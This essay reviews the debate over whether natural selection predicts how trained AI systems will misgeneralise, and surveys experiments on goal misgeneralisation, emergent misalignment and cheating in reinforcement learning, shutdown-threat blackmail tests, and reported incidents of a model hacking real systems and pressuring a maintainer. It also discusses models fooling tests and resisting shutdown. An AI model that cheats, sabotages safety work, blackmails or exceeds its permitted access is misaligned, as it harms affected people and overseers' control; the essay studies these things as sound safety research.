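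Her argument fits pretraining best. When she has finished praising it, Doomimir remarks that developers then immediately subject the model to reinforcement learning, which may give a single score to a long answer. Simplicia answers that developers usually penalise the model for drifting away from its pretrained behaviour. In a common version, the quantity that training raises is the average of

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

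where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and the current model give that response, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the current model gives some response a probability of one half. If the original model gave it one in ten, the penalty is about $1.6\beta$. If the original gave it one in a trillion, the penalty is about $27\beta$. Strange tricks for earning reward thus cost more than ordinary good answers.

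The penalty grows only logarithmically, however, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it. Simplicia also says that a little reinforcement learning seems safe to her *if* most of a model's ability comes from imitating people. But developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models skills, especially in mathematics and programming, as well as how to behave. The more of a model's skill comes from these rewards, the more its training resembles breeding hens according to how many eggs they lay.

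### Tools that natural selection lacked

In his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, William MacAskill listed several advantages that developers have over natural selection. Gillen answered that most of these apply to the whole process of building an AI rather than to a single training run, and that they help only if developers can spot and patch what goes wrong. Whether developers can do so varies considerably between advantages.

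MacAskill thinks the most basic difference is that evolution was not trying to make creatures that would maximise fitness in new environments, whereas developers will try to make AI systems behave well in situations they were not trained on. In a reply to a similar list by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, agrees that this foresight helps. A designer who foresaw condoms could have prepared humans for them, which evolution did not do. But developers would have to foresee technologies that don't exist yet. Harms imagines a person who becomes a computer program and then edits their own mind until they want only to do accounting. Practically nothing in a language model's training prepares it to decide how to treat such a being. He also doubts that AI companies are working hard enough on this kind of preparation.

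Developers can also watch an AI in a huge variety of situations, including ones designed to make it fail. Simplicia cites image classifiers as a success of this approach. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier give absurd answers. After researchers train it on such pictures, the changes that still fool it tend to affect people's perception too, which suggests that it has begun to process images more as people do.

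Passing tests gives only a limited guarantee. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, it passes them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a rough upper limit of $3/n$ on the failure rate. A model that passes 10,000 tests could still fail 3 times in 10,000, or 300 times in a million conversations. Even that limit assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will face, and that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Harms points out that smarter AIs are harder to fool about whether they are being tested. Belyaev's foxes, by contrast, did not change their behaviour in order to be selected for breeding. Christiano, despite his optimism about breeding, accepts that beyond some level of ability AIs with very different motives would all score well in training, because scoring well would protect their influence.

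MacAskill also argues that developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can shape an individual mind in fine detail, while natural selection could only choose among genomes that arose at random. Training does make such fine adjustments, but it makes them according to a score, and Harms thinks the score is the weak point. He argues that if slaveholders had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, their AI would have learned to defend slavery. More precise training would have made it better at defending slavery. This objection applies to training on people's immediate approval. Developers can use other standards, such as a written set of principles, but they then have to get the principles right.

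Developers can also partly inspect the inside of a model, while a breeder has no comparable way to inspect an animal's intentions. Christiano agrees that this work is hard but thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky raised the problem of what to do after finding a bad thought. If developers train the model until their detector stops finding bad thoughts, they may have removed them or only changed them into a form the detector misses. Charles Ofria had a similar problem with his digital organisms, which passed a test meant to screen out fast copiers and then copied fast anyway. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only as a check.

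The last item on MacAskill's list is that natural selection strongly rewarded creatures that spread and gathered resources, while developers can train against any such desire for power. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if training punishes a behaviour heavily enough, we should not expect to see much of it. Harms replies that training can punish only what a model actually does, and that as far as he knows developers do little training on simulated attempts to seize power. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he also argues that nearly every training run rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down, because these help with almost any task.

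This seems too strong as a general claim. A model that answers questions within a fixed budget gains nothing by trying to enlarge it, and developers can withhold the reward when they catch a model taking resources it was not given. The claim is more plausible for agents that work for hours with many tools, since taking extra access may help them finish the job and may go unnoticed. Harms proposes training an AI to be corrigible and giving it no other goal. He and Christiano disagree sharply about how dangerous the current course of AI development is, but both think corrigibility may be an easier target than human values as a whole.

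### Situations that developers can't test

Dogs' friendliness evolved while humans controlled their food and breeding, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat people if they had power over us, which they never have. Simplicia expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would stay roughly loyal as they became smarter than us, and would give humans a share in their "hyperdog star empire". The LessWrong writer who proposed the breeding analogy is less sure, because superintelligent dogs might want owners who play with them more than people do, and might replace us with such owners.

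One reader of Gillen's reply thinks the breeding analogy fails here and the evolutionary one succeeds. Modern people can change far more of their surroundings than their ancestors could. An AI that went from answering questions to being able to take over would undergo the same kind of shift, and developers can't test it in advance. If they granted power gradually, a disloyal AI would have reason to wait for more, as a disloyal general given one battalion would wait for the rest of the army. If they staged a fake opportunity to take over, an intelligent AI would probably not believe it. The reader compares this to testing how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy.

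The objection is strong against any plan that relies on testing alone. It is weaker for AIs that can't yet plan so far ahead, and developers will have many of those to study first. Christiano expects training to continue as intelligence gradually increases, so no method has to preserve good behaviour across one enormous jump. In his picture, slightly weaker AIs that people already trust would help judge each new one, as the friendly humans do in his breeding story. The plan is most vulnerable at the first judge, because an early AI with a hidden fault may approve successors with the same fault.

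Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, takes a position between the two camps in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motives might turn down a real opportunity to take power. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs doing so, and if developers must rely on it with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to an arrangement that doesn't require it.

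## What experiments show about the goals trained models acquire

Developers can't stage a believable chance for a model to take over the world, but they can train a model on something unusual and see how it behaves in other situations. Researchers have run many such experiments since about 2022, and some critics think the results should replace the evolution argument.

In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, peralice offers a failed prediction as a warning. In 2015 it seemed very likely to peralice that any AI able to behave intelligently would have obvious goals, because intelligent animals do. Language models then turned out to hold intelligent conversations with little sign of pursuing anything. (This is less true of the agents of 2026, some of which work towards one result for a day or more.)

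Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are harsher in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They point out that the chapter in which Yudkowsky and Soares explain why training goes wrong contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary chatbot, Mink, but practically no experiments.

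The online supplement to the book lists real cases. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares see this behaviour as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all thoroughly human, and rare in ordinary use. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and hardly anyone catches it plotting. They also ask what observation could count against the theory if good behaviour is dismissed as possible role-playing. In their view, suspecting a model of hidden motives requires specific evidence, just as it would to suspect a colleague of poisoning the home-made cookies they bring to the office.

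S.K., who annotated the essay on LessWrong, replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people. A model with the goal of taking over would gain nothing by trying, so the absence of attempts proves little about its goals. S.K. is right about takeover, but this reply also means that present evidence can't test the theory, which was the original complaint.

A commenter on peralice's essay worries, without mentioning evolution, that a low training loss is a poor guide to what a system will do in new situations. Researchers can test that claim on small models.

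### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an early test using CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before.

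The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal doesn't. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent learned to run to the end, much as people evolved a taste for sweetness rather than for energy. The agent has no genome, so the genomic bottleneck can't be the only cause of such failures.

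The result is historically important but modest. The agent was a small network that may have learned a habit of moving right rather than a goal, and anyone who had looked at the levels could have guessed what might go wrong. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels also made the failure much less common. Such failures are harder to prevent when nobody notices that the intended goal always coincides with something else in training.

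### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

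They also ran a control, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats as defining the effect. They kept the same vulnerable code but reworded the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the model was trained to write the same code in both cases, the broad misalignment must have depended on what the conversation implied about whoever was writing it.

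Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) soon showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was not limited to code. They wrote questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. For health, the effect appeared when only a quarter of the training answers were wrong.

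Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Such sparse feedback was enough, which suggested to them that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it. In its written reasoning, one of these models adopted a "bad boy" persona, using those words.

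Unlike the coin agent, which had earned a reward every time it ran to the end of the level, GPT-4o had never been rewarded for recommending bank robbery. Behaviours that share parameters can change together, but knowing this isn't enough to predict which ones will. Few people would have guessed that a model that gives bad advice about brakes would also show an interest in counterfeiting.

### Cheating in realistic training

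A developer is much more likely to accidentally reward a model for cheating than to deliberately train it on thousands of bad answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of such accidental rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own model training, choosing tasks on which those tricks would work.

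The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to cheating. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

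The most interesting remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost whenever it could, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Training rewarded the same actions under both prompts, but the new prompt made them the actions of an assistant that does what it has permission to do, rather than one that breaks rules. Breeders have no equivalent tool, because they cannot tell animals that a behaviour is acceptable only in one setting.

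The documents about cheating make the experiment somewhat less natural than its title suggests, though the internet contains plenty of similar material. OpenAI's researchers had found a milder effect in a model that learned to cheat on real programming problems. It scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

Reframing does not always work either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an experiment by Jose and Stastny in which documents describing cheating as acceptable failed to prevent broad misalignment once the model learned to cheat. Permission to cheat may work quite differently in a prompt than in background documents.

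*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models that learned to cheat while a prompt put them in a role, such as "Competitor". The cheating stayed largely within the role, with a score of 34.6 points on a measure of how narrow the change was. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a model first trained to respond in that role just as it would without one. The score fell to 2.0, which means the cheating had spread nearly everywhere. This suggests that a prompt keeps a bad habit from spreading mainly when the model already acts like a different character under that prompt.

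### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict". Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, but researchers have since learned a fair amount about when and why it happens, which makes it a weaker example of unpredictability than it first seems.

The OpenAI team checked which of 2.1 million features inside GPT-4o had become more active after the bad training. The most important one responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. When the team increased this "toxic persona" feature's activity in the normal GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. When they reduced it in the badly trained models, misaligned answers became less common.

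They attribute this to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the words of heroes, villains and sarcastic columnists. If the model is then trained to give bad medical advice, strengthening a character who would give such advice is a quick way to lower the loss, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in open models back to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Amplifying a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of such directions while a model trained on bad data prevented the broad misalignment.

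Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that training on bad data switches the model to an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before it had seen any of that data to measure how close 822 test questions were to it. After training, the model gave more evil answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. A model that was only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the data, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, cut the misalignment by about half on average.

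These accounts conflict less than Li and colleagues suggest. When the OpenAI team changed the persona feature directly, the model's behaviour changed too, which is strong evidence that the feature affects behaviour. Li and colleagues have good evidence that no single mechanism controls misalignment. They identified the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model worse. Different kinds of bad data probably strengthen different mixtures of characters and habits, and the effect is greatest on questions that resemble the data.

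Someone could have calculated much of the pattern before training began. This matters for the evolution argument because the second alien in Yudkowsky and Soares's story had no way to run such a calculation on the ancestors of humans. But the researchers knew which behaviour to look for, because others had already found it by accident. It is much easier to predict which questions will draw out a known fault than to predict a fault nobody has seen.

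A little further training can appear to undo the damage. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and it almost completely stopped giving misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it has nothing to do with code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery, but it came mostly from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. When the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly switch the model between good and bad behaviour. Measurements of misalignment are also rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with the same overall misalignment rate can behave badly in quite different ways, so a low rate may hide a large change in one kind of bad behaviour.

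### Teaching a model good character

If bad examples can spoil a model's general character, good ones might improve it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this from the start of training. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same ordinary web text and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of that text. For two others, about 1 per cent of the training text consisted of invented articles, stories and lectures about AIs facing difficult choices. The AIs behaved well in one set and badly in the other.

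The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do, each with two answers to choose from. The misaligned answer usually had an obvious attraction, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. One group of questions described situations like those in the invented documents, and a second group described situations the documents didn't cover.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, matching questions | Misaligned answers, other questions |
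|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining on text about good AIs reduced misalignment much more than pretraining on text about bad AIs increased it. The benefit extended to questions the text didn't directly cover and persisted after post-training. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the post-trained model that had been pretrained on text about good AIs chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one pretrained only on web text. Surprisingly, after the same post-training, the model pretrained on text about bad AIs also did better than the one pretrained only on web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training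 to target.

These small models only chose between two printed options, which is much simpler than pursuing a goal as an agent. Anthropic reported a more demanding test of larger models, in which Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail when an engineer in a fictional scenario was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model worked as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. As evidence, they note that the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

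Researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar temptations and refused every time. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the responses so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* had the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. The principles come from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models.

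This experiment also shows that a model can do well on one test and still misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had learned from the broader material. A developer selecting models only by their blackmail scores would have kept both.

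Other results support the same conclusion. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for language models on text about a set of principles. The text contained no harmful requests, but the add-ons made the models better at resisting users who tried to trick them into causing harm. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends describing who the model is ("I am risk-averse") instead of listing what it should do in each situation, but reports weaker results with one family of models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested four leading models as programming assistants inside an imaginary AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research in these tests.

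These results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of "you don't get what you train for". Developers described a character in writing, and the models behaved more like it in situations that the training did not include. Natural selection had no equivalent of this written description. The improvements are in behaviour, though, and a model could in principle behave this way for several reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

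### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Khursheed and colleagues taught five rules to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. Two of the other rules were arbitrary preferences, one for American companies and one for certain cheeses, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked. The training did work, as the trained models nearly always picked the cheeses they had been taught to prefer.

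The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests if these were phrased as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of such requests before this training and 82 per cent after 60 steps. The models with the five rules had reached 60 per cent by then, and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. Continuing to reward the models for following the rules on some of the other prompts slowed the increase, but the rate still reached 65 per cent. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models with rules learned to cheat too.

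The rules had more effect on what the models wrote before answering. In 92 per cent of harmful answers, the models with rules first argued that the rules did not apply. One reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in only 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and otherwise often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. When rewarded for harmful answers, a model that had learned a rule against harm mostly learned to argue that it did not apply. These results come from one small model, and some effects of the good training lasted. For example, the models with rules still cheated less than the original on written tasks that did not resemble the programming ones.

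Larger models have done something similar outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it to them. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is normal in such tests.

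In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it must be in a simulation. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July but later said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what it wrote.

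Its researchers had by then shown the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had described its surroundings as real in about 1 per cent of cases. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. At one point, the model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent, but it attacked just as often. It stopped uploading the software the way it had before only when it was told explicitly that the target was real.

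A month later, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an incident in its own tests in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

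Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to understand what its makers want but not care. These incidents fit the part about understanding but are weaker evidence for alien goals. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models in its four incidents had a goal other than finishing the assigned exercise, and none tried to hide what it had done. Finishing the exercise was roughly what the developers had asked for, but the limit on how to do it failed. This looks more like the result of breeding hens only for egg count than like a secret plan.

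The behaviour was also easy to interrupt. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only certain systems were part of the exercise, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns. If the model took three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. The model probably had neither a settled desire to attack, since one sentence could stop it, nor a settled commitment to the limits, since the reminder's effect weakened within three turns. The word "goal" may therefore suggest more stability than the model's motivation had.

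In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause, though adding more training on good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning. Barnett and colleagues expect this kind of repair. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as companies found and patched problems. But this repair came after the break-ins, and Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe because they had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

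The new figures are also hard to interpret, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, since Mythos 5 had written the same thing while it was attacking real people.

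## Whether AI abilities will jump as human abilities did

Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did. This would not reassure Soares, because he expects an AI's good behaviour to fail when its abilities suddenly spread to fields far from its training. A good record before that jump would be weak evidence of how the AI will behave afterwards. One of his main reasons for expecting such a jump is that humans have already made one.

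### The sharp left turn

Humans reached the Moon even though, as Soares notes, natural selection never favoured people for being good at rocket engineering. Brains that had evolved for foraging also worked for physics and chemistry. By evolutionary standards, this happened almost instantly. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the history of life, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. With machines, humans can now fly far faster and higher than any other animal, and carry far more weight.

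Soares thinks that some AI will eventually generalise as humans did and master physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. It would not have to redesign itself first, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

He also predicts that the AI's alignment will fail at the same time. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many simulated worlds. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game and gives good answers to moral questions, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. When the AI's abilities then increase rapidly, its training to accept shutdown stops working, although its training against wishful thinking still works.

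Soares argues that an AI can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from many different tasks, so training keeps pulling it towards general competence. Competence is equally useful for almost any goal, so nothing comparable pulls the AI towards the goals its developers intended. Avoiding shutdown also helps with most goals, and a better planner is more likely to notice this. A LessWrong review headed *Sharp Left Turn* complains that many readers miss this mechanism and think Soares merely observed that abilities have generalised further than alignment.

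Soares is therefore making one claim about speed and another about alignment, and either could be true without the other. Even in humans, the two events did not happen together, since the great fall in births came thousands of years after farming began. Natural selection works too slowly to correct much in that time, but developers with a comparable warning period could study the system and correct it.

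### What culture saved from death

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies, because only genetic changes reliably pass to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned, so each generation could build on it.

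Pope estimates how much difference this made. Suppose a brain makes two small learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year, so one brain makes

$$2 \times (3.15\times 10^{7}) \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^{9}$$

updates per generation, which Pope rounds to 1.2 billion. Natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

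This is a very rough estimate. It treats one brain update as worth one generation of selection, though Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more. The result also depends on how much culture preserves. If culture preserved only one part in a billion of what people learned, it would be barely faster than genes. But the estimate shows how a species' abilities could jump without a sudden improvement in its brains. Brains could have improved gradually for a very long time, with little effect on human abilities until people began to preserve what they learned.

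To create the same opportunity, AI developers would have to train huge numbers of small models for billions of steps each, delete them all, change the design slightly and start again. In practice, they put most of their computing power into one large model and use much smaller ones to tune the training procedure. Pope also mentions a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in an inner learning process as in the outer one, but other researchers soon got similar results with almost none of the inner process.

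Developers do waste some effort by training each new model from scratch. But if every model uses $k$ times as much computing power as the one before, all its predecessors together used at most

$$\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k^2}+\frac{1}{k^3}+\dots=\frac{1}{k-1}$$

of what the new one uses. For $k = 10$ that is about 11 per cent, and for $k = 3$ it is half. Reusing all of it perfectly would help, but not by a factor of anything like 100,000.

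### Exploding cars and two other routes to fast progress

Pope compares evolution to a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other manufacturers worry that their own cars will explode too as they become more powerful. Then they discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and use landmines as hubcaps. They no longer have to worry that their cars will explode for the same reason, though they still have to design safe fuel tanks. Pope thinks the jump in human abilities is equally uninformative about AI, because we know what caused it and developers have no reason to copy it.

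He does not rule out very fast progress. AIs might contribute to AI research, and progress might speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They might also gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments and learning from the results much faster than human scientists can. He considers self-gathered data the riskier route, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on details of its design, and repeated rounds of gathering data and training on it could leave the model with strange values.

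Pope expected progress along these routes to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to manage, because developers could experiment on early versions. He also expected that abilities would spread only as far as new training data allowed, and that methods for keeping AI aligned would mostly carry over.

### Whether an explained jump is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answers that understanding why something happened in one case does not make that case irrelevant to others. If the most successful car company in the world had fitted landmines to its cars, he would trust other car companies less too. He also argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring about AI. Since we observed the opposite, he thinks we should be at least somewhat more worried.

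Pope replied that how much the human jump should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would have been if such processes had no general tendency to produce jumps. Suppose someone initially gives such a tendency a 20 per cent chance, and thinks it would have made the human jump certain. The table shows what chance they should give the tendency after learning that human abilities did jump.

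| Chance of a human jump without any general tendency | Updated chance that there is a general tendency |
|---|---|
| 5% (the jump would be surprising) | 83% |
| 100% (culture alone guarantees it) | 20% |
| 52.5% (an even chance that either row above is right) | 32% |

Mowshowitz is right that if a steady history would have been reassuring, a jump must be at least slightly worrying. Pope argues that the update is tiny if a steady history was practically impossible, and he says such a history would contradict nearly everything he believes about how such processes gain abilities. The example in the last row seems fairer to both, since few people should be certain of Pope's explanation. In that example, evolution is some evidence for a jump in AI abilities, but much weaker evidence than Soares suggests.

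Mowshowitz also argues that Pope's routes to fast progress resemble culture more than Pope thinks. People improve how they teach each other and create teaching material, much as an AI might improve AI training or gather its own data. Pope sees a moderate resemblance when an AI gathers data but little when it improves training, since humans have never been able to redesign their brains.

### How little we know about the human jump

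Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts the premise that death erased nearly everything animals had learned. Many animals teach their young or learn by imitation. Beavers leave dams behind, and mothers pass on useful microbes. In parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. If so many animals could already pass on what they had learned, and doing so offered an enormous advantage, it would be odd if none had gained that advantage before humans evolved.

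One reader replied that these channels are far weaker than speech, and that young beavers don't inherit a tradition of improving the dams. This reply defends a narrower version of Pope's account, in which the important change was that improvements began to accumulate. But it also makes the cause of the jump less clear.

Kulveit suggests that culture became a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread between brains. Suppose each person who knows a technique passes it to an average of $R$ people in the next generation. After $t$ generations, the number of people who know it is multiplied by $R^t$. Over 50 generations, that number falls to about 0.5 per cent of its starting value if $R = 0.9$, and grows about 117-fold if $R = 1.1$. A small improvement in memory or speech could therefore have moved human culture from constant forgetting to rapid growth.

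Kulveit also describes an imaginary world in which reciting one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by half. An animal there could have more than enough capacity to learn the string and still never come across it. If the human jump depended on a lucky discovery like this, AI abilities might jump too, and measuring how much AIs can learn would not show when. He doesn't claim that this happened, but he thinks we understand the beginnings of culture too poorly to rule it out.

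The archaeological record doesn't point clearly to a single cause either. Human ancestors made stone tools about 2.5 million years ago, so they were probably passing on some skills long before their abilities rose sharply. Much later, farming began independently in several places within a few thousand years. One commenter on the dispute guesses that genetic changes kept reorganising the human brain for most of the last 300,000 years, long after it reached its present size. If so, culture and genes both contributed to the jump.

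### AIs that continue to learn

In his 2025 review of the dispute, Steven Byrnes gives less weight to evolution than to what happens when AIs learn continually on their own. Such learning requires ways to generate ideas, select the good ones, and accumulate them so that later ideas can build on them. Human scientists have done this for centuries without anyone more advanced to teach them. The program AlphaZero did it by playing against itself, but only within games such as chess and Go. Language models, by contrast, learned mostly from ideas that people had already generated and selected.

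Byrnes expects future AIs to run the whole cycle themselves. Their knowledge and options could then go far beyond what their developers had in mind when choosing the rewards, leaving the developers in the same position as Ev, his imaginary designer of humans. Byrnes accepts that alignment can, in one sense, generalise further than ability, since a person can want to cure a disease without knowing how. But someone who learns enough to create entirely new options also has to decide what to do with them, and an old motive may not lead to the choice its designer would have wanted.

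Pope thinks this kind of learning is limited because a system can improve itself only while it can tell its better outputs from its worse ones. That is easy in chess, because the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. It is much harder to judge which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. In most fields, he expects the system's judgement of quality to become less accurate, at which point further training stops helping. Mowshowitz notes that the system will also learn any mistakes in that judgement, and that repeated rounds of training may make them worse.

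### Reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning

Since 2023, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One reader asked whether this now meets Pope's conditions for a human-style jump, which include an unsupervised inner process with vastly more resources than the outer one. Whether it meets the resource condition depends on whether one counts steps or computation. Suppose developers update the model's parameters once after 1,000 attempts, each 50,000 pieces of text long. The model then takes 50 million reasoning steps per update, which is only about 25 times fewer than Pope's ratio of 1.2 billion. But training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as generating it, so unless developers discard most of the attempts, neither process gets vastly more computing power than the other.

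Developers can also reward or penalise particular parts of a model's reasoning, whereas natural selection can't pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through genes. The model keeps what it has already learned from one attempt to the next, including about human values.

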